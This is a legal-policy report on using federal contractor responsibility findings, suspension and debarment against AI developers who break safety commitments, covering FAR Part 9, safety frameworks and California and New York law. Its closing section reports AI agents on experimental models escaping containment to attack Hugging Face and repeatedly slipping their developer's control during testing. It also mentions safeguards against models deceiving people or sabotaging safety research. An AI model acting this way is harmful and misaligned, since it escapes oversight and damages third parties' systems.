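# Responsibility determinations and debarment as sanctions for AI developers' safety lapses

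## What exclusion from federal contracts is, and what AI developers have promised on safety

Exclusion from federal contracts officially bars a company from winning new business with the United States government. Federal agencies spend roughly $750 billion a year on contracts, and their policy is to buy only from companies that their officials judge responsible, meaning honest and able to do the work. A company that fails this test may lose a single award. If the failing is serious enough, an official can exclude the company from new awards across the executive branch, usually for up to three years.

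The developers of the most capable AI models became federal suppliers only recently. Over much the same period, they published promises about how they would test those models for dangerous abilities and what they would do if they found any. Some of those promises now have the force of state law. The developers wrote them without procurement in mind, and the exclusion rules were written without AI in mind, so readers need some knowledge of both to see how they might be related.

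### The exclusion system

Part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing, deals with the fitness of contractors. Before every award, the contracting officer, who has authority to award and administer the contract, must affirmatively find that the winning bidder is responsible. This finding is called the responsibility determination. One of the standards, as Mondaq's *A Long Overdue Update* notes, is a "satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics". A bidder found not responsible loses only that contract and can compete for the next one in front of a different officer.

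A separate official, the agency's suspending and debarring official, makes decisions about the company as a whole. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026), this official can suspend or debar a company. A suspension is temporary. It requires only "adequate evidence" of wrongdoing and lasts while an investigation or court case runs. It generally has to end after 12 months if nobody has started legal proceedings, though an Assistant Attorney General can ask for more time, according to *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting*, a primer by McAdams, Elling and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight. A debarment runs for a fixed period, generally no more than three years, and requires firmer proof: a conviction, a civil judgment, or a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct more likely than not took place.

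Adequate evidence is a fairly low standard, and an indictment is enough by itself to meet it. Agencies are to consider how much information they have, how credible it is, whether anything corroborates the important allegations and what they can reasonably infer.

The official can decide not to exclude a company even when misconduct is proven. The legal test is present responsibility, meaning whether the government can trust the company now. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lists sixteen factors and a catch-all to help decide this, including whether the company reported the problem itself, whether it disciplined the people involved and how far the wrongdoing had spread. Once a cause for debarment exists, the company has the burden of showing that debarment is unnecessary. A case can also end in an administrative agreement, in which the company accepts compliance duties and monitoring to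 stay eligible for contracts.

These decisions take effect across the government through a public list of excluded companies on SAM.gov, the website of the System for Award Management. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's common purchasing, operates the system. An agency that excludes a company has three working days to add it to the list. The entry gives the company's name and address, the agency that acted, the cause, the effect and the date on which the exclusion ends. Contracting officers must check the list after bids arrive and again immediately before they make an award. A listed company cannot receive new awards unless the head of the buying agency finds a compelling reason to deal with it. The list also includes companies that have only received notice of a proposed debarment, because the bar on new awards begins with the proposal, before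 the company has responded.

Congress has also written exclusions into particular statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* (2015) listed 17 of these statutory debarments. Unlike FAR exclusions, they are often mandatory, the statute often fixes their length, and the heads of purchasing agencies generally cannot waive them. Congress meant them as punishments that would induce companies to obey the statute, whereas agencies may use FAR exclusions only to protect the government. Their scope and length vary. A contractor that underpays its workers on federal construction, in breach of the Davis-Bacon Act, faces three years of exclusion across the government. A conviction under the Clean Air Act excludes only the facility where the offence arose, until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that the company has corrected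 the problem.

Supply chain risk orders come from national security law. They let senior officials keep a supplier's products out of government systems because the products could pose a danger there, without finding that the supplier broke a rule. In 2026 the Defense Department used this kind of power against Anthropic, an American AI developer, and Anthropic sued.

| Route | Who decides | On what proof | For how long | With what scope |
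|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonresponsibility finding | Contracting officer | The officer's own judgement; a bidder fails if the information does not clearly show that it is responsible | One award | That contract only |
| Suspension or debarment | Suspending and debarring official | Suspension: adequate evidence. Debarment: a conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence | Suspension: while the investigation or case runs. Debarment: generally up to three years | New awards throughout the executive branch |
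| Statutory debarment | The official whom the statute names | A conviction or an official finding, depending on the statute | As the statute provides: often three years, or until the company fixes the problem | From a single facility or agency to the whole government |
| Supply chain risk order | Senior officials such as the Secretary of Defense or of Homeland Security | A finding of supply chain risk; no proof of misconduct | No fixed term | The products or suppliers in the order, for the systems and agencies it covers |

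The FAR is being rewritten, and the White House budget office, OMB (2026), calls the rewrite the most significant since the regulation was created more than four decades ago. The FAR Council published interim wording for Part 9 in August 2025, in its *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). Virtually all agencies have adopted the interim texts, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Council proposed a permanent version of Part 9 on September 18, 2026 and took comments until October 19, but it gave no date for a final rule, so the old text officially remains in place for now.

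### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do at set thresholds. Most of the promises are conditional. If a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the developer commits to having certain safeguards in place before going further.

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own within a year. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted. They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a model's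 risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. This last promise is strongly worded, but the commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for a company that ignores them.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI tracks a model's abilities in three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels in each, High and Critical. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses similar thresholds, called critical capability levels.

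One weakness of using such a framework to judge misconduct is that the company that wrote it can change it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In the third version of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to stop training a model if its safeguards had fallen behind, and gave more weight to a published safety roadmap and periodic risk reports. Whether a developer has broken its framework therefore depends on which version was in force when it acted.

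How easily a breach can be shown also depends on the wording of the promise. A company that promised a test and released the model without running it has plainly failed to do what it said. A breach is much harder to show when the company ran the test and judged its safeguards sufficient, but outside experts disagree. Both cases could be a safety lapse, which here means a developer's failure to do what its framework, a contract or a law requires for the safety of its models.

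### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California was the first state to give these promises legal weight. Its SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. The law applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computational operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

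A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework has to explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and secures its models against theft. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law leaves the content of the promises largely to the developer, but a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, and the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

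New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter in its original form, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The original covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, while the final text adopts California's two tiers. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer now risks up to $1 million the first time it violates the law and up to $3 million each time after that.

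The central duty in New York's RAISE Act is close to California's. Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). Both states also require developers to report serious safety incidents. New York goes further by creating an office with rulemaking power within its Department of Financial Services (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The attorney general can sue under the Act, but private parties cannot (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 no developer could yet have violated it. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three.

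The federal government has tried to overturn such laws but has not yet succeeded with either of these. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single "minimally burdensome national standard", and on January 9, 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). As Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains, an executive order cannot override state law on its own. That takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. In March, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) identified the California and New York frontier laws as the most likely first targets. But in April the department joined xAI's suit against a different kind of law, Colorado's act on "high-risk" AI systems, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

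Congress has not settled the matter either. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Ten days later the Associated Press reported that federal legislation had stalled while the states pressed ahead (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). After the November midterms, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith still expected the patchwork of state laws to survive and considered a federal standard only a possibility (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

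### How agencies buy frontier models

Some agencies deal directly with the developer. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. The OpenAI deal was an "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement for prototypes that falls outside the FAR.

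Civilian agencies more often order through GSA, whose catalogues, called schedules, list products on terms GSA has already negotiated. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, and Google offered its Gemini package for 47 cents.

An agency can also get a model through its existing cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to frontier models on their government clouds, and together with Oracle they hold the Defense Department's main cloud contract, which has a ceiling of $9 billion. In these purchases, the agency contracts with the cloud company or a reseller, and the model's developer may have no contract with the government.

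Suppose a developer that supplies the government through one of these paths breaks a safety commitment, either its own promise or a duty under state law. Could federal officials exclude it under their existing powers? If those powers do not fit the case, what new rule or statute would?

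## The contracting officer's decision on a single bidder

A contracting officer makes a responsibility determination before every federal contract, so this exclusion power comes up most often. It is also the first point at which the government could decline to buy from an AI developer because of a safety lapse. The officer formally has broad discretion to do so, but officers nearly always find the winning bidder responsible, and the rules give them good reasons to.

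### How the officer decides

The August 2025 model text of Part 9, published on the government's *FAR Overhaul* site, requires a bidder to affirmatively demonstrate that it is responsible. Without "a clear indication of responsibility", the contracting officer must find the bidder nonresponsible, so missing information is supposed to count against the company.

A bidder must meet seven general standards: adequate money, the ability to meet the schedule, a satisfactory performance record, a "satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics", suitable organization and controls, suitable equipment, and eligibility under other laws. The list follows 41 U.S.C. 113, which defines a "responsible source". Because Congress put the integrity standard in statute, the officials now rewriting the FAR could not abolish it. Neither the statute nor the FAR defines integrity.

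Some of the officer's information comes from the bidder. Above the simplified acquisition threshold, generally $350,000, a bidder must certify whether it has had a conviction or civil judgment in the past three years for offences such as contract fraud, bribery or making false statements. It must also disclose pending charges, recent contract defaults and federal tax debts above $15,000. If the bidder reports any of these problems, the officer must ask for more information and, if the answer concerns charges, judgments or taxes, alert the agency official who handles debarment. The answer does not by itself disqualify the company.

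The officer must also check the Federal Awardee Performance and Integrity Information System (FAPIIS) database before any award above the same threshold. It holds records such as contract terminations, past exclusions, earlier nonresponsibility findings and legal proceedings, but it covers proceedings only if they are connected with a federal contract or grant. If California fined a developer $1 million under SB 53 for ignoring its own framework, the fine would not normally appear there. The developer would not normally have to certify it either, unless the judgment was for something on the list, such as a false statement about its safety work.

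The officer can also consult publications, customers, trade associations and other agencies. Schwabe's *Part 9*, the law firm's line-by-line comparison, shows that the model text weakens the older FAR instruction on such sources from "should use" to "consider using."

A contracting officer who finds a small business nonresponsible must refer the matter to the Small Business Administration. If that agency issues a Certificate of Competency, the officer must award the business the contract, even if the original objection concerned integrity. The largest AI developers are too big to qualify for this protection, but it could help a start-up that sells a product built on one of their models.

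### What an officer could do with evidence of a safety lapse

Suppose a developer promised to test every new model for biological weapons risks, released one without running the tests, and then bid to supply that model to an agency. An officer who read about this in the press could ask the company to explain itself. If the explanation was unconvincing, the officer could reject the bid on one of three grounds.

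The most obvious standard to apply is integrity. It isn't limited to crimes or breaches of law, so a broken voluntary promise could count. The argument is strongest if the developer lied to customers or regulators by saying it had run the promised tests. It is much weaker if the developer openly revised its voluntary framework before the release, as it had reserved the right to do. The officer would then have to explain why the company is not honest enough to hold a federal contract. Officers have little to guide them, because two rules that tied the integrity standard to a company's record of obeying the law, one issued in 2000 and the other in 2016 under a 2014 executive order, did not survive.

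A less obvious ground is the standard on organization and controls, which covers "quality assurance measures, and safety programs" that apply to the goods or services the bidder will supply. This wording suits a factory better than a language model, but an officer could reasonably apply it to a model that lacks the safeguards its developer promised. The officer would not have to accuse anyone of dishonesty or record the finding in FAPIIS, which holds only findings about performance or integrity. But the lapse has to bear on the purchase. Poor security around an unreleased research model would be hard to bring under this standard unless it also endangered the service the agency is buying.

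The third ground, the performance record, is the officer's strongest, provided that the safety promise was a term of an earlier contract. Under the model text, officers are to presume that a bidder is nonresponsible if its recent contract performance was deficient. The older text required it to be "seriously deficient", so the rewrite made the presumption easier to trigger, perhaps by accident. The company can still rebut the presumption by showing that the problem was beyond its control or that it has taken corrective action.

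Often no officer determines whether the developer is responsible. The Defense Department's 2025 agreement with OpenAI was an "other transaction", to which Part 9 does not apply. For purchases through GSA's schedules, GSA assesses the seller's responsibility once, when it awards the schedule contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency that also hears bid protests, held in *Advanced Technology Systems* (2006) that agencies need not repeat the determination for each order. When an agency gets a model through a cloud company, the officer assesses the cloud company, which is generally supposed to vet its own subcontractors. The officer may assess a subcontractor directly if that is in the government's interest, but is not required to.

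### Why officers rarely look hard at ethics

A contracting officer finds a bidder responsible by signing the contract, and doesn't need to explain the finding separately in writing. To reject a bidder that would otherwise have won, the officer must sign a statement of the grounds. If the contract is above the threshold and the ground is performance or integrity, the officer must also enter the finding in FAPIIS within three working days, and the entry generally becomes public two weeks later. Under the Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026), a copy also goes to the suspending and debarring official.

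The contracting officer usually gathers evidence about a bidder's responsibility after bids arrive, while the office that needs the product is waiting for it. The standard sources contain little about AI safety. The officer is poorly placed to judge whether a developer's evaluation of cyberattack risk was good enough, since even specialists who have read the full results may disagree.

Fear of a protest also discourages contracting officers from finding a bidder nonresponsible. A company that loses a contract it had effectively won, and gets a public mark against its integrity, has a strong reason to challenge the decision. A timely protest at GAO normally freezes the award, or work under it, for up to 100 days. Awarding the contract can also draw a protest from a losing bidder, but that bidder has a much harder case to make.

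### How GAO and the courts review the decision

GAO generally will not hear a protest that the winning bidder was not responsible. Its rules make exceptions only when the winner failed a specific, objective test of responsibility in the solicitation, or when evidence raises serious concerns that the contracting officer unreasonably failed to consider available relevant information or violated a statute or regulation. When a company protests a finding that it is nonresponsible, GAO asks whether the finding had a reasonable basis and usually defers to the officer.

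GAO sustained a protest under the second exception in *FCi Federal* (2014). The winning bidder was an affiliate of USIS, which vetted people for security clearances. The Justice Department had accused USIS of skipping quality reviews that it had promised on hundreds of thousands of background checks. Although no court had yet ruled on the allegations, GAO found that the contracting officer should have considered them properly and had not. The case is fairly similar to that of a developer that skips promised safety tests, with the important difference that USIS owed its reviews to the government under a contract.

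A bidder can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The leading case is *Impresa Construzioni Geom. Domenico Garufi v. United States* (2001), about a services contract at an American naval air station in Sicily. The Navy had found the winner responsible, although the man who had controlled it was accused of Mafia involvement and bid rigging. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, held that a court can overturn a responsibility determination that lacked a rational basis or in which the agency violated a regulation or procedure.

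Courts presume that a contracting officer acted properly, and the Federal Circuit did not require officers to write explanations. But the evidence in this case raised enough doubt about the Navy's reasoning for the court to allow a deposition of the contracting officer. The Court of Federal Claims then set the determination aside in 2002 because the officer had not made an informed judgement about the company's integrity.

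Under these cases, a losing bidder could protest an award to an AI developer by arguing that the officer ignored a state enforcement action or credible press reports about a safety lapse. If the protest succeeded, the officer would usually only have to consider the evidence and decide again. The officer could still find the developer responsible and document the decision better.

### When repeated refusals become a debarment

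A nonresponsibility finding applies to one contract, but other contracting officers will see it in FAPIIS and must consider it. If several of them reject the company for the same reason, they have in effect debarred it without the notice and chance to respond that debarment requires. Lawyers call this de facto debarment, and it is unlawful.

The classic case is *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980). Old Dominion supplied dairy products to American forces in the Far East and had almost no other business. After auditors alleged irregularities, contracting officers rejected the company for lack of integrity without first telling it about the charges. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this violated due process. If the government effectively bars a company from government work by questioning its honesty, it must tell the company of the charges as soon as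 possible and give it some opportunity to answer before acting, though not necessarily a full hearing.

GAO has generally accepted several nonresponsibility findings against the same company within a short period if each contracting officer made an independent judgement on current facts. A company that alleges de facto debarment usually has to show that the agency intended to stop doing business with it. If an agency told all its contracting officers to reject a particular developer until the developer restored a safety commitment it had abandoned, that instruction would be proof of such intent.

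Responsibility determinations cannot serve as a general sanction. An officer can lawfully turn down a developer for a particular contract, and would be wise to raise the allegation with the developer first. An officer who believes no agency should buy from the developer should refer the case to the suspending and debarring official. Many cases already go to that official under the rules on certifications and FAPIIS.

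### The rewrite of Part 9 and the loss of special standards

Most officers making these decisions now use the model text. The government's adoption list, also on its *FAR Overhaul* site, includes 25 agencies for Part 9, among them GSA and the Defense Department. The Defense Department's version took effect on February 17, 2026. The Departments of Energy, Commerce and the Interior are not listed for Part 9, though all three have adopted other rewritten parts.

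Much of Part 9 rests on statute, so the FAR Council mainly shortened it and made its language plainer, according to Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations*. But the Council also removed section 9.104-2, which would have been useful here. It required contracting officers to develop "special standards of responsibility", with help from specialists, when a purchase or class of purchases needed them. The officer put the standards in the solicitation and applied them to every bidder. The model text keeps only the section's number, marked "[Reserved]".

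An agency buying a model for biodefence research could have used this section to require bidders to show that independent experts had tested their safeguards. The officer would then not have had to argue about the meaning of integrity, and GAO would have had a definite test to enforce. But the old text gave unusual expertise and specialized facilities as typical reasons for a special standard. A demand that a company keep every safety promise it has ever made, whatever the agency was buying, would have fit that text poorly.

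The permanent version of Part 9 is still only a proposal, FAR Case 2026-011, which also covers Parts 27 and 47 (*FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*). The proposal probably leaves special standards out too. This round of revisions has gone further than the model text (Wiley, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026), and restoring a deleted section would reverse that direction. This is only an inference, and the final rule could still differ.

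Even if 9.104-2 has been permanently removed, an officer could probably still write an AI safety standard into a solicitation. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* quotes a principle from the rewritten Part 1 that if a practice serves the government's interest and no law, order or regulation addresses or prohibits it, officials may assume they can use it. The officer would lose the section's explicit backing and would still have to show that the requirement met a real need of the agency, since procurement law forbids conditions that restrict competition unnecessarily. A developer that could not meet the standard would probably protest on that ground. Another possibility is a qualified bidders list, which admits only companies that have already passed set tests. Schwabe notes that the official guidance on the new Part 9 encourages these lists.

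The FAR Council would have to add a government-wide standard to the regulation. President Trump's April 2025 order that began the overhaul allows only provisions that are "required by statute or essential to sound procurement", so the Council would first have to conclude that an AI safety standard was essential. The rewritten Part 1 also makes provisions without a statutory basis expire after four years unless the Council renews them. A standard that Congress required by statute would avoid both problems.

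## Whether a safety lapse is a ground for debarment

When a contracting officer refers an AI developer to the suspending and debarring official, the official must first find a ground for excluding it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lists the permitted grounds in sections 9.406-2 (debarment) and 9.407-2 (suspension). Neither section mentions AI or unsafe products, but a safety lapse can still fit some of the grounds. How well it fits depends more on where the developer made its safety promise, and whether it told the truth about keeping it, than on how dangerous the lapse was.

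### The grounds and how they fit

Several grounds for debarment require a conviction or a civil judgment. They cover fraud or crime in obtaining or performing a public contract, antitrust violations in bidding, and dishonest acts such as theft, bribery, falsifying records and making false statements. They also cover any other offense showing "a lack of business integrity or business honesty" that seriously and directly affects the company's present responsibility.

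No federal law makes it a crime to release a model without testing it, so a conviction for the lapse itself is unlikely. Prosecutors could more easily charge a developer with lying about the lapse, because knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime. It is harder to say whether a lapse that ends in a cyberattack is a crime, because the main federal hacking offense requires intent and the company may say that its model acted without instructions.

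A civil judgment is easier to obtain than a conviction, and the regulation defines it broadly. In both state and federal courts, it covers verdicts, as well as settlements that dispose of a case and create civil liability for the alleged wrongs. A developer that settles a state lawsuit over its safety claims might therefore give a federal official a ground for debarment, although it would probably argue that a settlement without an admission creates no such liability.

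The regulation defines the ground called "unfair trade practice" as only three things: import violations found by the International Trade Commission (mostly patent disputes), breaches of export control agreements, and knowingly false certifications about a product's foreign content. The definition does not cover misleading customers about safety. An AI developer could breach an export control agreement, but skipping an evaluation would not be such a breach.

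Other grounds are very specific. An official can debar a company for a false "Made in America" label, for owing more than $10,000 in federal taxes, for failing to keep a drug-free workplace, or for a false certification about arms control treaties. An official can also debar a company for knowingly failing to disclose certain crimes or overpayments. No similar ground covers a false statement about a product's safety, unless the statement leads to a conviction or judgment.

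A serious breach of a government contract is a more useful ground, because the official needs only a preponderance of the evidence. The regulation's two examples are willful failure to perform and a history of failed or unsatisfactory performance.

The last, residual ground covers any other cause "of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects present responsibility. It does not require a breach of law or contract. Agencies often use it when they have good evidence of fraud but no court has ruled. The official still has to connect the misconduct to the company's present responsibility, so reckless conduct is not enough if it gives no reason to distrust the company as a supplier now.

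The grounds for suspension largely mirror those for debarment, as McAdams and colleagues note, but two differences matter for safety lapses. First, an official can suspend a company on adequate evidence that it made false statements, without waiting for a judgment. Findings of fact or law by a federal, state or local body are adequate evidence in themselves, although a civil complaint is only an allegation. Second, the suspension list does not include breach of contract, so an official would have to use the residual ground to suspend a company for that.

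In the best-known case of exclusion after a safety failure, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP in November 2012 over the Deepwater Horizon disaster, citing a lack of business integrity. But BP had just agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and to obstructing Congress, so the agency did not have to rely on broken safety promises alone.

### One skipped evaluation in four versions

In the earlier example, a developer promised to test every new model for biological weapons risks and then released one without running the test. Suppose it sold that model to federal agencies and nobody was hurt. Each version below keeps these facts and changes only the legal status of the promise.

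If the developer promised the test only in its published framework, the residual ground is the only realistic one. The official must show that the framework in force on the release date required the test, that the developer did not run it, and that this failure casts serious doubt on whether the government can trust the company. The first two points may be easy to prove. For the third, the official would want evidence of something worse than a missed test, such as messages showing that managers knew the test had not been run and told the public otherwise. The developer would answer that the promise was voluntary, that no agency relied on it, and that its experts thought the test unnecessary because the model was no more capable than the previous one. Having since run the test and fixed its release process would help the developer show that it is responsible now.

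In the second version, the developer repeats the promise in a bid or a certification. The possible grounds are then fraud in obtaining a contract and making false statements. The tense of the statement matters because "We have tested this model" was false when written if the developer had not done the testing, whereas "We will follow our framework" was false only if the developer already had no intention of doing so.

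The government could sue under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. It would also have to prove that the statement was material and that the developer either knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called the materiality standard demanding. If an agency keeps paying in full after it learns of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A developer would use this argument against any agency that heard about the missing test and kept using the model. It might also say that its sales staff made an honest mistake, or that it had promised to follow the framework only as amended from time to time.

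A judgment would give the official a clear ground for debarment. Without a judgment, the official could suspend the company on adequate evidence or try to debar it under the residual ground.

The official's case is strongest if the agency wrote the evaluation into the contract, because breach of contract does not require dishonesty. The official must prove that the term covered this model, that the developer breached it, and that the breach was serious enough to justify debarment. Deliberately skipping the test would be a willful failure to perform. Missing a test through confusion probably would not justify debarment on its own, though several missed tests might amount to a history of failure. The developer would look for wording that allowed it to substitute another test, or argue that the agency accepted the model without asking for the results. If the agreement was an "other transaction"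 outside the FAR, the developer could also dispute whether it was a government contract for this purpose.

In the fourth version, SB 53 creates a legal duty, but breaching it is not automatically a ground for federal debarment. The debarment grounds mention no state regulatory laws except antitrust statutes. If California's attorney general sued and won, the federal official would have a civil judgment, but would still have to establish that a developer's failure to follow its own framework is an "offense" that shows a lack of business integrity, which is arguable. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and a judgment that the developer violated that ban would fit the false statements ground much better. Before any judgment, the official would have to rely on the residual ground, as in the first version, but with a somewhat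 stronger case because the developer had broken a law as well as a promise.

The developer would answer that a violation with such a small maximum penalty hardly makes a company unfit to do business with, and might add that its framework was ambiguous. A federal official might also hesitate to exclude a major supplier for breaking a state AI law while the Justice Department is challenging such laws.

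### Should breaking a voluntary promise count?

The argument for treating a safety lapse as a ground for debarment is that present responsibility is about honesty and reliability, and a company that quietly ignores a public promise lacks both. The factors an official should consider include whether the company had effective internal controls at the time, whether its managers understand how serious the misconduct was, and how much harm could have resulted. A frontier safety framework is the developer's internal control for its most dangerous products, and it is ineffective if the developer does not follow it.

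Agencies may also have relied on the developer's promise. Most federal buyers cannot test a model for biological weapons risks themselves, so they depend on what the developer publishes. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments made their promises to governments as well as to the public.

A developer that was free to change its promise openly had little excuse for leaving the promise in place and breaking it. This weakens the reply that nobody should rely on a promise its maker can withdraw at any time. Developers can argue on that basis that a breach looks more like a paperwork failure than a sign of bad character if the company could have avoided it by editing a document the day before the release.

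A better objection is that the terms are vague. An official cannot easily decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and a company can be honestly mistaken about it. A lawyer would add that officials should use the residual ground only for misconduct as serious as the frauds, thefts and failures to perform listed before it.

The strongest objection is that debarring developers for broken safety promises would encourage them to promise less. A developer that promised ten evaluations and ran nine could be debarred, while a rival that promised two and ran both would be safe. SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework, but it doesn't prevent a weak one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) treats how detailed the frameworks should be as an open question. The objection is realistic, since Anthropic dropped a major commitment from its policy even without any threat of debarment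 for breaking it.

On balance, breaking a safety promise should be a ground for debarment only if the developer hid the breach or lied about it. An ambitious developer that admitted its failures would then have little to fear. The claim that agencies relied on the promise also needs evidence, such as a purchase file in which the agency cited the developer's safety framework as a reason for choosing the model.

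### Alleged breaches in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, no suspension or debarment proceeding over any of the cases described here had become public. A formal proposal to debar would be hard to hide because it puts the company on the public exclusion list. But a quiet inquiry could have begun, because an official can first send a "pre-notice letter," which excludes nobody and does not appear on the list. The Defense Department's supply chain action against Anthropic was not a debarment, and it followed a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models.

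In 2025 critics mostly complained that developers published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short report on testing and limitations, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had described the March release as experimental, said it was meeting its commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card only in August, though its adviser Dan Hendrycks said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

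These promises were voluntary, and the disputes were mainly about publication. An official would have struggled to debar any of the three companies for publishing reports a few weeks late or for disagreeing about which models needed a report.

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered a duty to have safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

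OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and was using proxy tests. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law let OpenAI write and change its own plan. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

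This case would be a poor basis for debarment. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation of the framework in the safety report it published with the model. The official would first have to decide what the framework meant, and then show that OpenAI's reading was dishonest as well as wrong. The critics' best point is that OpenAI could have clarified the wording before a release that depended on it.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is more serious. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026)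 reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The month after the attack, OpenAI called for the law to go further, although the company had lobbied against it in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, citing the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled customers and the public by saying that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. He also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that Bonta seemed to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with his office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

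Of all these cases, this one seems the most likely to produce a ground for debarment. A judgment that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards would come close to a civil judgment for making false statements. A judgment for nuisance alone would give weaker support for debarment, because a company can create a public danger without being dishonest. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from his investigators. If true, that would count against the company, since debarment decisions take cooperation with investigators into account. These are still allegations, and a federal official who wanted to act on them would have to gather evidence independently.

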